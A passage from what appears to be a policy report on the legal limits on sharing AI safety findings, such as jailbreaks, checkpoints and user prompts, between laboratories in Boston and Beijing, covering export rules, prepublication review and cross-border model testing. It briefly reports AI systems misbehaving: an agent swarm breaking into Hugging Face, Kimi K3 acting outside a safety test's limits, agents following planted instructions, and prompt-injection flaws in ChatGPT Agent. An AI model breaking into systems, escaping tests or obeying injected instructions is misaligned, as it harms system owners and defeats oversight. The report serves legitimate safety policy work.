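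The order tells officials to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The White House said officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but this doesn't help a laboratory in Beijing. The exclusion for published information applies only to unclassified material, and giving classified test questions to a Chinese university without authority would be a crime. The government could share the questions with an ally under a security agreement.

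Secrecy keeps the questions in the government's benchmarks out of training data, so the scores should stay meaningful for longer. But outsiders can't check the benchmarks, and Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute objects that the public cannot judge whether they are good or even relevant. American and Chinese officials discussing a dangerous model might also have no common score. To get one, the two laboratories would have to use a public test such as ExploitBench, whose questions developers can see.

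The order also created a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can work with the government to find and repair software flaws. Participation is voluntary, so the jailbreaks from Boston wouldn't have to go there. China's industry ministry also collects reports of software flaws, but product makers there must report them.

### Europe

Suppose a laboratory in Amsterdam joins the project and offers the chats of 12,000 Europeans. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has no minimum number of people, so it protects even one person's chat. It makes some allowances for research, such as letting researchers reuse data collected for another purpose, but it doesn't exempt them from its rules on sending data abroad.

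The easiest transfers are to places whose data protection the European Commission has approved, which don't include China. In the United States, the approval covers only organisations that have joined the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, and most universities aren't eligible. The Amsterdam researchers would normally have to sign a standard contract with each partner and assess whether the partner's government could access the data. For an occasional transfer, they could instead ask each user for explicit consent. Truly anonymised chats would fall outside both the GDPR and China's personal information law.

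Remote access counts as a transfer here too. In May 2025 the Irish regulator fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because staff in China could access European users' data and the company had not shown that the data had equivalent protection there.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to red-team them and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American and Chinese figures. The AI Office could therefore learn about failures in both Chinese and American models. But Article 78 requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. They may exchange it with a foreign regulator under a confidentiality agreement, but this exception would not help a university laboratory.

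The duty applies to officials and others who help enforce the Act, so the Amsterdam researchers can share their own findings. European export controls could still cover attack software, although they exempt public information and basic scientific research.

### A verdict on each item from Boston

The table assumes that the Beijing university is not on the Entity List and that neither laboratory's funder objects. "Free" means the same here as in the table for the Chinese laboratory.

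| What the Boston laboratory wants to send | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Made-up prompts | Free |
| Real prompts with health details of up to 10,000 people, and no location or biometric data | Free |
| Real prompts with health details of all 12,000 people, unpaid, for a joint paper | Free |
| The same prompts, for money | Forbidden, unless a federal grant authorises the transfer or the Justice Department licenses it |
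| The same prompts, in return for checkpoints | Uncertain, so Boston should ask the Justice Department first |
| Jailbreaks that are public or will appear in the paper | Free |
| Undisclosed jailbreaks, sent to the affected model's developer | Free, unless the developer is on the Entity List |
| Undisclosed jailbreaks, sent to Beijing | Probably free if they are simple prompts; licensed if they contain controlled attack technology |
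| Published weights | Free |
| Recordings of a published model's activity on made-up prompts | Free if the team intends to publish them |
| Checkpoints of a closed model above 10^26 operations | Licensed on paper, though the Commerce Department isn't enforcing the rule |
| The classified benchmark | Forbidden |

### What can move both ways

The two legal systems block different parts of the exchange. Chinese law makes it hard for the Beijing researchers to send their undisclosed jailbreaks, while American law may let the Boston researchers send theirs. The Boston researchers' main obstacle to sharing model internals is that they don't own the closed model.

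| Material | Beijing to Boston | Boston to Beijing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up prompts and test scores | Free | Free | Both ways |
| Real prompts without sensitive details | Free | Free | Both ways |
| Real prompts with health details of all 12,000 users | Needs a security assessment | Free if unpaid | One way until the Chinese regulator approves |
| Public jailbreaks | Free | Free | Both ways |
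| Undisclosed jailbreaks | Probably forbidden | Often free | One way, to Beijing |
| Published weights | Free | Free | Both ways |
| Unpublished checkpoints of the largest models | Needs registration now and perhaps a licence later | Needs the developer's agreement and, on paper, a licence | One way at best, to Boston |
| The American classified benchmark | Does not apply | Forbidden | Not at all |

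The laboratories could start with published weights, public jailbreaks and prompts stripped of sensitive details. To make the comparison more equal, Boston could replace the closed American model with an open one, such as Google's Gemma 4. Each team could then download both models and record their activity on the same made-up prompts. The teams would learn less about the most capable American systems, but neither would have to wait for a company to hand over its checkpoints.

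Each laboratory can usually report undisclosed jailbreaks to the developer of the affected model, even in the other country. The Beijing laboratory can report a flaw in an American model, for example, and the Boston laboratory can report one in Kimi K3. The laboratories would not get each other's full lists of jailbreaks, so they could not test whether an attack on one model also works on the other.

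The Boston team might instead send jailbreaks in exchange for checkpoints from the Beijing team, so that each sends what its own law makes easier to send. The Boston team should leave its users' health chats out of the trade, because the checkpoints might count as payment for them.

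## What review before publication does to safety findings

American, Chinese and European export rules all make some exception for published work. Publication is therefore the main lawful way for the laboratories in Boston and Beijing to share sensitive findings without a licence, and anyone who can block a paper controls whether they can share its findings this way.

A refusal to allow publication can also restrict private sharing. If a reviewer tells the Boston team to keep a dataset secret, the team can no longer email it to Beijing as material it intends to publish, and may need a licence to send it. A ministry or employer can stop a Chinese developer from releasing a checkpoint openly, even if the technology controls would allow it.

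### Who reviews findings, and on what grounds

Governments mostly look for threats to national security. One American method is the invention secrecy order, which forbids patent applicants from disclosing their inventions. Landau explains in *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense* that the Patent Office must impose an order whenever the head of a defence agency requests one. In the 1980s it issued about 350 new orders a year and received about 50 petitions for relief.

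Funders can make prepublication review a condition of a grant. In December 1980, the US National Science Foundation funded a project by the cryptographer Leonard Adleman on condition that he report any results that might need classification and delay publishing them for up to 60 days while officials decided. Wallerstein (1982) recounts in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology objected to this wording and negotiated a different version for another cryptographer, Ronald Rivest.

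The US National Security Agency (NSA) checks its employees' work for classified and other protected information before publication. According to NSA's *Prepublication Review*, it accepts only full and final texts, which is awkward for co-authors who are still exchanging drafts. In guidance archived in 2013, NSA told authors to allow at least 30 working days and said the duty to submit work for review lasts for life. Aftergood (2016) complained in *Fixing Pre-Publication Review* that such reviews across the government had become increasingly onerous and contradictory.

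| Type of review | Who decides | Grounds | Time | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government: secrecy order on a patent application | The defence agency that requests it | Harm to national security | The order must come within six months of the application, and normally needs yearly renewal | Petition for relief |
| Funder: the NSF's 1980 grant | Officials with power to classify | The results may need classification | Up to 60 days | None in the grant clause |
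| Employer: the NSA | The agency | Protected information, or conflict with official policy | At least 30 working days | Within the agency, then in court |
| Employer: an AI company | The company | Its own policies and contracts | Up to the company | Up to the company |

### The NSA and cryptography papers

In 1977 Joseph Meyer, a member of the engineering society IEEE, wrote to warn it that presenting important new cryptography papers at its upcoming symposium might break the law on arms exports. His letter gave only his home address, but he worked for the NSA, which said he had acted on his own. The symposium went ahead, and faculty advisers presented some of their students' papers so that the advisers' universities would defend the presenters if the government prosecuted. The government took no action.

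The Patent Office imposed a secrecy order on George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin who had invented an encryption device. Under the order, he faced two years in prison if he described the device's principles to anyone except federal agents. The order included no reasons and no end date. The government withdrew it in June 1978, after public protests.

The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then asked academics to help find an arrangement, and warned that the agency might otherwise seek new legislation. The American Council on Education formed a group of nine, which included the NSA's general counsel. The group considered compulsory review but rejected it, partly because its members had no security clearances and couldn't judge how much secrecy the agency needed. It recommended a voluntary trial instead:

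1. The NSA would name the research areas it wanted to see, after consulting the technical societies.
2. Authors would send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal, so the two reviews would run at the same time.
3. The agency would reply promptly and explain any changes it wanted as far as it could.
4. An author who disagreed could go to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser.
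5. Authors and journals could ignore the result.

By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers and raised security concerns about two, so it changed at most two. Wallerstein reports that everyone involved was satisfied with how those two cases ended. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) found that the procedure was still in use, that the NSA had asked for only a few changes, and that there seemed to be no lasting chilling effect on academic research.

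These figures cover only the authors who chose to take part, and someone with an alarming result could have stayed away. The NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through, and it disliked having to race a journal's referees. By contrast, Davida, who sat on the group, dissented because he thought voluntary review could lead to compulsory review and that basic research was hard to separate from directly applicable knowledge. Review had not become compulsory by 1996.

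Cryptography was also unusually easy to review. Only a few dozen researchers worked in the field, they published fewer than 100 papers a year, and the NSA understood the subject as well as anyone. An agency reviewing AI safety papers today would face a much larger field, with many authors it had never heard of.

Secrecy orders continued alongside the voluntary system. In July 1986 three Israeli computer scientists, Uriel Feige, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir, applied for a US patent on a way to prove identity without revealing the secret that proves it. They presented the work in Israel, Europe and the United States that summer. In January 1987 the Patent Office, at the US Army's request, ordered them to keep it secret and to report every foreigner they had told. The researchers could have been punished for violating the order, but the method could not be made secret again because they had already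 presented it publicly. The government lifted the order, officially because the inventors weren't American. Landau describes colleagues calling well-placed people, and thinks the NSA probably stepped in to help.

### Two bird flu papers

In August 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, submitted papers on how bird flu might come to spread between mammals. The US National Institutes of Health had helped pay for both projects. In December its biosecurity advisers recommended that the journals, *Science* and *Nature*, publish the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments.

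The advisers had no legal power over the journals, but the journals and authors held the papers back while the debate continued. Scientists with a good reason were still supposed to get the full details, but there was no system for choosing those scientists or sending them the details. Withholding the details from the public would also have weakened the case for treating them as published research. A flu laboratory in a country with many infected birds might then have needed an export licence to receive the details.

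At a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012, experts favored full publication after a delay. The American advisers reviewed revised versions in March, approving Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. The papers appeared in May and June, about five and six months after the first recommendation.

The Dutch government also required Fouchier to get an export licence before he could send his paper to *Science*. European rules exempt basic scientific research, but the government decided that his work didn't qualify. He applied under protest and received the licence in April 2012. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, and an appeal court set that judgment aside in 2015 without deciding whether the exemption applied. A publication exemption therefore offers less protection than it seems to if officials can decide before publication that a paper doesn't qualify.

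It is hard to say what the delay achieved. The journals eventually published the methods, so the delay held them back by some months at most, and nobody is known to have misused the papers since. But that does not show that the next publication would be safe. The dispute did give experts outside the United States time to object, and their objections helped change the result.

### China's 2018 measures and the vetting of COVID-19 papers

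In March 2018 China's State Council issued measures on managing scientific data. They make data from publicly funded research open by default, with exceptions for state secrets, national security, privacy and other interests. If a foreign journal asks for the data behind a paper, the authors must first give the data to their own institution. Sharing data that involves state secrets abroad requires approval from the authority above the institution.

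For most data, the measures require researchers to deposit a copy with an institution before publication, but they don't require a ministry to approve each paper. The institution could easily use that step to stop publication. The measures set no deadline for approving the sharing of secret data and provide no special appeal against a refusal.

The rules for COVID-19 research were stricter. In April 2020 CNN reported on notices that Fudan University in Shanghai and the China University of Geosciences in Wuhan had posted online and then removed. Under these notices, papers on the origin of the virus needed approval from a university committee, then the education ministry, and finally a task force under the State Council before they could be submitted to a journal. Universities had to check the academic value and timing of other COVID-19 papers. In December 2020 the Associated Press published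 internal documents showing that the task force controlled data as well as papers.

The notices, as reported, contained no deadline and no way to appeal. They also didn't limit the review to dangerous details, so even a harmless paper about the virus's origins had to wait. Chinese officials had some reason for caution, since weak early papers about the virus were spreading widely. But a political committee is poorly placed to judge scientific quality, and journals already had referees for that.

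Scientists from the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention collected samples at a Wuhan market in January 2020, but foreign researchers first saw much of the genetic data from those samples in early 2023. The head of the World Health Organization said China should have shared the data three years earlier. The public record doesn't show how much of that delay came from prepublication review.

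### Zhang Yongzhen's laboratory

Zhang Yongzhen, a virologist in Shanghai, received a sample from a patient on 3 January 2020. That day, China's National Health Commission told laboratories not to release information about the new disease without permission. Zhang's team had the virus's genome by 5 January and alerted health officials. On 11 January Edward Holmes, a colleague in Sydney, made the genome public for the first time by posting it online with Zhang's agreement.

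The next day the Shanghai authorities closed Zhang's laboratory for "rectification". The South China Morning Post reported in February that they had given no reason and that the laboratory had repeatedly asked to reopen. Zhang told Time magazine in August that the closure had not lasted long. In 2024 Zhang camped outside a laboratory after being told to leave it. The centre that hosted it said the building needed renovation and other space had been offered. After the protest became public, Zhang said the centre had tentatively agreed to let the work continue. The evidence doesn't show that the 2024 dispute was punishment for the release four years earlier.

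The benefit of the release is much clearer. Moderna and its American government partners settled the design of their vaccine on 13 January, two days after Holmes posted the genome. Even a quick review of 30 working days would have held the genome back until late February. When people need findings to defend themselves in an emergency, a good review process therefore has to let authors publish before review and protect those who do.

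### The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

Until recently, AI companies published discoveries about cryptography fairly freely. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes two attacks that researchers found with Claude Mythos Preview, one on a proposed digital signature scheme called HAWK and one on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected systems in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quoted in July, thought the timing was ideal because the world was choosing new encryption standards and public attacks would show which ones deserved confidence.

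*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the government since the summer about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The government asked them to pause. According to *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters report, Anthropic had been on hold since October and Google's work stopped almost completely in November. OpenAI had paused too. VandeHei said it was unclear whether every company had complied.

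On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, and they said they had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They also said the newest American standards were unaffected and urged everyone to switch to them quickly.

This was prepublication review in practice, though no known rule required it. Unlike the voluntary system of the 1980s, it came with a request to stop some of the research. Geo News reports that the NSA is also considering a "first look" at significant findings and security clearances for sensitive work. It is unclear whether these would be formal requirements, or who would enforce them. Some cryptographers from other countries fear that the government will classify their work and forbid them to see it.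 A clearance requirement would probably exclude a Chinese doctoral student in Boston.

Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) accepts careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research itself. Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer who co-founded a company that sells encryption products, argues that people trust encryption because it has survived repeated attacks, and that no country or small group of companies can keep a mathematical discovery to itself. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not.

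Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thinks the government is right to decide who sees such findings and when. On 8 December, the NSA denied that it was slowing technology down and said it was protecting AI companies from spies while advancing research, according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms to defend against foreign spies* (2026).

The case for withholding the methods is strong, at least for now. An attacker could use them immediately, while Anthropic and OpenAI expect to need until the first half of 2027 to move their own systems to safer encryption. Defenders can already act on the general warning. The case for stopping research is weaker. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and noted that by some estimates Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If that gap applies to cryptography, the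 pause has used up most of the time American researchers had to find a weakness first and warn people.

### When a company controls its researchers' findings

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, citing a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and it denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

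The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. He said talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

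The public accounts don't include what information the researchers shared, so it's unclear who is right. A company has good reasons to protect its model weights and its customers' data. But a safety researcher at another company who reads about the case may decide not to send the Boston laboratory even a permitted finding, because the penalty for misjudging what is permitted is so severe. Clear written rules on what staff may tell outside evaluators would reduce that fear without forcing a company to reveal its secrets.

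### No known rule for AI papers

Neither the United States nor China appears to have a published rule requiring government review of AI papers in general. In the United States, a 1985 presidential directive makes classification the normal way to control federally funded fundamental research and leaves unclassified results unrestricted unless a law provides otherwise. Particular grants, contracts and jobs can also require review. In China, many universities require a secrecy check before authors submit a paper, and the 2018 data measures still apply.

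Some review instructions may be unpublished. Outsiders learned of the 2020 vetting in China because two universities briefly posted notices online, and the American talks about cryptography stayed secret for months. The two laboratories should therefore ask their universities, funders and company partners about review before they start, and ask again if the subject becomes politically sensitive.

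VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew, and that the government has rejected or pulled back several. Although this review applies to models, it can also delay papers, because researchers can't easily publish tests of a model whose existence is secret.

### What delay costs

Delay can quickly ruin a bargain like the monthly exchange of red-team findings between Boston and Beijing. Each batch gave the recipient 5 points and took 2 from the sender. If a batch loses half its value every 49 days, the median time between a leading laboratory's major releases in 2026, it is worth 5 × 2^(−*d*/49) points to the recipient after a delay of *d* days.

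| Delay from review | Value on arrival | Lowest chance of another month at which sharing pays |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 40% |
| 7 days | 4.5 | 44% |
| 30 working days (about 42 days) | 2.8 | 72% |
| 60 days | 2.1 | 93% |
| 90 days | 1.4 | Sharing never pays |

After about 65 days, a batch of jailbreaks is worth less than it costs to send, so the 60-day review limit that suited a cryptography grant in 1980 would be almost useless for them.

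Reviewers also have to count the harmless papers they delay. Let *q* be the share of papers that really need changes, *H* the harm that each of those changes prevents, and *L* the average loss from reviewing a paper. Review is worthwhile if *qH* exceeds *L*. If the NSA was right about both papers that worried it, *q* was 2 in 46, so the harm prevented by each change had to be more than 23 times the average loss from a review. That was plausible for cryptography because authors sent their papers to the agency and the journal at the same time, which kept *L* small. It is much less plausible for a rule that holds up every paper on a subject.

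### The designs that did least damage

The NSA's voluntary system has the best record of these cases. It covered a narrow field and added little delay, and authors usually got reasons for any change. The vetting of papers on the virus's origin had none of these features. A narrow scope probably helped most, because it spares harmless papers from review and leaves reviewers with few enough papers to answer quickly.

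A deadline works only if the authors may publish when it passes, as the NSF's clause allowed. Otherwise, a busy official can block a paper by doing nothing. There is less evidence about formal appeals, since Wallerstein mentions no case that reached the five-member committee. But second opinions mattered elsewhere. The bird flu advisers changed their minds after reviewing revised papers and hearing from experts abroad, and Davida and Shamir escaped their secrecy orders through publicity and influential friends. A doctoral student may have neither publicity nor influential friends, and would need a formal appeal.

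The two laboratories could ask the reviewers of their exchange to answer within seven days for jailbreaks and 30 days for datasets, to name the specific entries they want removed, and to let each laboratory tell the other about any removal. Fast review would help with the datasets, methods and overall results that both laboratories may lawfully publish, but not with undisclosed jailbreaks from Beijing.

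## What cross-border AI testing has achieved so far

Government AI institutes have tested models together since 2024, but only with allies. American and Chinese officials haven't announced any joint tests. Their talks have mostly been about continuing the dialogue and warning each other of accidents.

### What British and American testers share

In April 2024, Britain and the United States agreed that their AI safety institutes would work together. Later that year, both institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1 before the companies released them. Each institute ran its own tests of hacking, biology and software development, and they published the results together.

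The American institute tested o1 on 40 public hacking challenges. The model solved 45 per cent of them, and the best comparison model solved 35 per cent. The British institute also used private challenges that it had written itself, so outsiders cannot verify those scores.

By 2025 the institutes were also passing red-team findings to companies. OpenAI gave the British testers versions of its systems with some safeguards switched off, and let them read the reasoning of an automated safety monitor. The testers sent back more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. The American testers found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. An attacker who combined the flaws with a misleading instruction could take control of the agent's computer about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business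 day and later described them publicly.

These reports went to the company that could fix the weaknesses. They are a precedent for the warnings that the laboratories in Boston and Beijing can already send to developers, but not for the laboratories sharing jailbreaks with each other.

### Three exercises by an international network

The two institutes also belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which ten governments launched in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. China isn't a member, but a group of Chinese institutions formed a counterpart to the national institutes in February 2025.

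The network began with a pilot. According to NIST, the American standards agency that houses the US institute, testers from the United States, Britain and Singapore ran three public benchmarks on Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B between October and November 2024. One tested school mathematics, another reading comprehension, and the third general knowledge in 14 languages. The testers knew that at least two of the benchmarks were probably too easy to reveal much about a good model, but they used them because they wanted to learn how to run a test together.

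The testers learned that small differences in method could change the scores. For example, a tester has to decide how much randomness to allow in a model's answers, and whether to accept "18 dollars" when the answer key has "18". If testers in Boston and Beijing made these choices differently, they might mistake a difference between their methods for a difference between their models.

In February 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes published a paper on an exercise about AI safety in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the work. The Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists the other participants as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea. It does not list the United States.

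The participants tested two open-weight models on more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili, Telugu, Mandarin and Cantonese. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. An AI model and human reviewers both graded the answers. The AI and human grades sometimes differed, and the AI judge was more reliable in some languages than others. The participants recommended clearer guidelines for the reviewers, more testing of the AI judge's instructions, and translations that fit the local culture. For instance, a literal translation of a request to forge an identity card might name a document that doesn't exist in Kenya, so the answer would show little about how the model treats a realistic request.

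The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents, which are AI systems that can plan and carry out tasks with software tools. Singapore AISI's *Evaluation Report on "Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains"* describes tests for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. Singapore led the tests for leaks and fraud, and Britain led the cybersecurity tests. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The participants used tasks from public benchmarks and tested open and closed models.

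Agents did much worse than chatbots had. The British institute, UK AISI, reported that models behaved safely in about 40 per cent of the English tests of leaks and fraud, slightly more often than in other languages overall. Even in the best combinations of model and risk, they passed only about 60 to 70 per cent of the tests, compared with about 99 per cent in the language exercise. This comparison is rough because the two exercises used different models and subjects. The small gap between English and other languages is also weak evidence that agents behave more safely in English, since a score of 40 per cent would have a margin of error of about 10 points if a language had 100 tasks.

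| Testing | What crossed borders | What did not |
|---|---|---|
| British and American tests, from 2024 | Access to unreleased models, reports of weaknesses, scores | Model weights; Britain's private questions |
| Network pilot, 2024 | Test settings and scores | Anything secret, since the questions and model were public |
| Language exercise, 2025 | Translated prompts, human judgements, scores | Private users' data |
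| Agent exercise, 2025 | Tasks, grading methods, scores | The closed models' weights |

The network mostly shared methods. Its members said the scores weren't the main purpose of the exercises. They published what they learned, so a laboratory in Beijing can use it without being a member. The British and American institutes shared more sensitive findings, but with fewer people.

### The US-China talks

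American and Chinese officials held their first dedicated talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The Americans treated AI as a matter of national security and technology governance, while China also saw the talks as a way to stabilise the wider relationship. The meeting produced no joint project. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, but Xiao points out that the two governments went more than two years without another official AI dialogue.

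Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart their governments' dialogue on AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson who described an agreement to talk but mentioned neither a safety pact nor joint red-teaming. Lim and Kok report that the governments hadn't formalised the dialogue at that point.

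The first session took place in September, as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). That setting makes it easier to bargain over safety alongside tariffs, which Thorbecke warns against. The talks went ahead despite a dispute earlier that month. On 8 September, three American government agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by training on their output. China called the accusation groundless. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September, and Bessent said the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security.

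Xi visited Washington later that week. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. Both announce a dialogue on risks and benefits, another exchange in November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what the notifications would contain. A week later, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) still described the notification system as something the United States would propose. The governments may have agreed to set up a channel before agreeing what to send through it.

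On 10 November Bessent gave the clearest indication yet that the talks might cover testing. According to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" before release. That would mean sharing methods, but not necessarily test results, let alone jailbreaks.

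Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips. There, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. His remarks don't mention the incident channel or an exchange of testing methods (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

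As of early December, both governments have agreed in principle to set up the alert system, but they haven't published its rules or announced that it is working. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What would count as an incident

In July 2026, a swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in would clearly have warranted a warning if the rule covered any serious loss of control, but if it covered only threats to national security, American officials could reasonably have decided that they did not have to warn China.

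Open-weight models raise another difficulty. According to EconoTimes, Bessent wants each country to be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) lists Moonshot's Kimi K3 among the models that have acted outside the intended limits of a safety test. Anyone can run Kimi K3 on their own computers, so if it escaped from a test in Texas, Moonshot and the Chinese government might find out only after everyone else. For such models, a rule based on where the incident happened would work better than one based on who made the model.

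Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggests in China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026) that the Chinese and US governments name the departments responsible, decide which incidents require notification, and hold regular discussions between officials and technical experts. Companies would have to take part too, since they usually learn of an incident first. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that private-sector involvement was missing.

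Even a well-designed channel might fail in a crisis. American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary.

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren therefore recommend regular meetings instead of an emergency hotline. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers discuss dangerous encounters at sea and in the air. They argue that such dialogues last when the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides get something useful from them. China cancelled the maritime talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives,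 visited Taiwan. The two sides resumed them in April 2024. This suggests that an AI dialogue could survive a similar interruption, but a 20-month gap would make it useless for sharing jailbreaks.

### Exchange outside government

Scientists have met more regularly than officials. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together senior researchers from China, the United States and other countries since October 2023. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed "red lines" that AI systems should never cross, such as copying themselves without human approval or helping to build weapons of mass destruction. The dialogues continued in Shanghai in July 2025, even though the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which had co-hosted the Beijing meeting, was by then on the US Entity List.

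Other meetings have covered policy in more depth. *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), describes a two-day meeting in Dubai in November 2025. More than 30 Chinese and American participants discussed how to sort AI risks into tiers and what each side means by "loss of control". In August 2026 Chinese officials and scholars met Americans in Beijing for talks that included AI, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026). "Track 1.5" means that officials and private experts both take part.

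These meetings produce statements and definitions rather than test results. AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI, reports that a Tsinghua expert has suggested technical exchanges on safety evaluation and "joint or parallel" exercises in which the two countries work through an imagined AI accident. This could bring the meetings closer to research. Parallel exercises would be easier to arrange because each team could use its own models at home, and the teams would compare only their decisions.

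Chinese organisations have also published work that foreigners can use without joining any dialogue. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI released a framework for managing the risks of the most advanced models. The laboratory also published tests of leading models in seven areas, including hacking, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. It sorted the results into green, yellow and red zones, and put no model in red. Concordia AI runs a public platform that compares the risks of models from Chinese, American and European developers. Researchers abroad can read and dispute these methods and scores, but can't always see the prompts and answers behind a score.

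### Testing a rival's model without asking

American testers don't need China's permission to examine open-weight models. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed American institute, published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents based on that model were on average 12 times as likely as those based on the most advanced American models to follow instructions that an attacker had planted to divert them from a user's task.

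The center that tested DeepSeek's models belongs to the US Commerce Department, and the Commerce Secretary presented the results as proof of American dominance, which gave Chinese readers a reason to be suspicious. But they could repeat the tests on DeepSeek's models because the company had published the weights. Published weights also made possible the joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 in 2026.

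Chinese testers can do the same with open American models. But ABC News notes that Anthropic and OpenAI restrict access in China, so Chinese testers may struggle even to send questions to America's best closed models. One-sided testing still helps both countries if the developer reads the results and fixes its model, but it doesn't commit either country to giving anything in return.

### Which exchanges were reciprocal

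The table applies the three-part test for reciprocity: continued contributions, a delivered return and survival of a serious dispute.

| Exchange | Shared methods | Shared findings | Reciprocal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| British and American institutes | Yes | Yes, including some weaknesses | Not yet tested by a serious dispute |
| International network | Yes | Yes, in published reports | No for the United States, which is missing from the last two exercises; untested for the others |
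| Official US-China talks | Planned | None announced | No, because neither side has yet delivered anything |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | General principles | None of a sensitive kind | Yes, in a limited sense |
| Published Chinese safety work | Yes | Yes | No, because nobody promised a return |
| American tests of Chinese open models | Yes, if published | Yes, if published | No, for the same reason |

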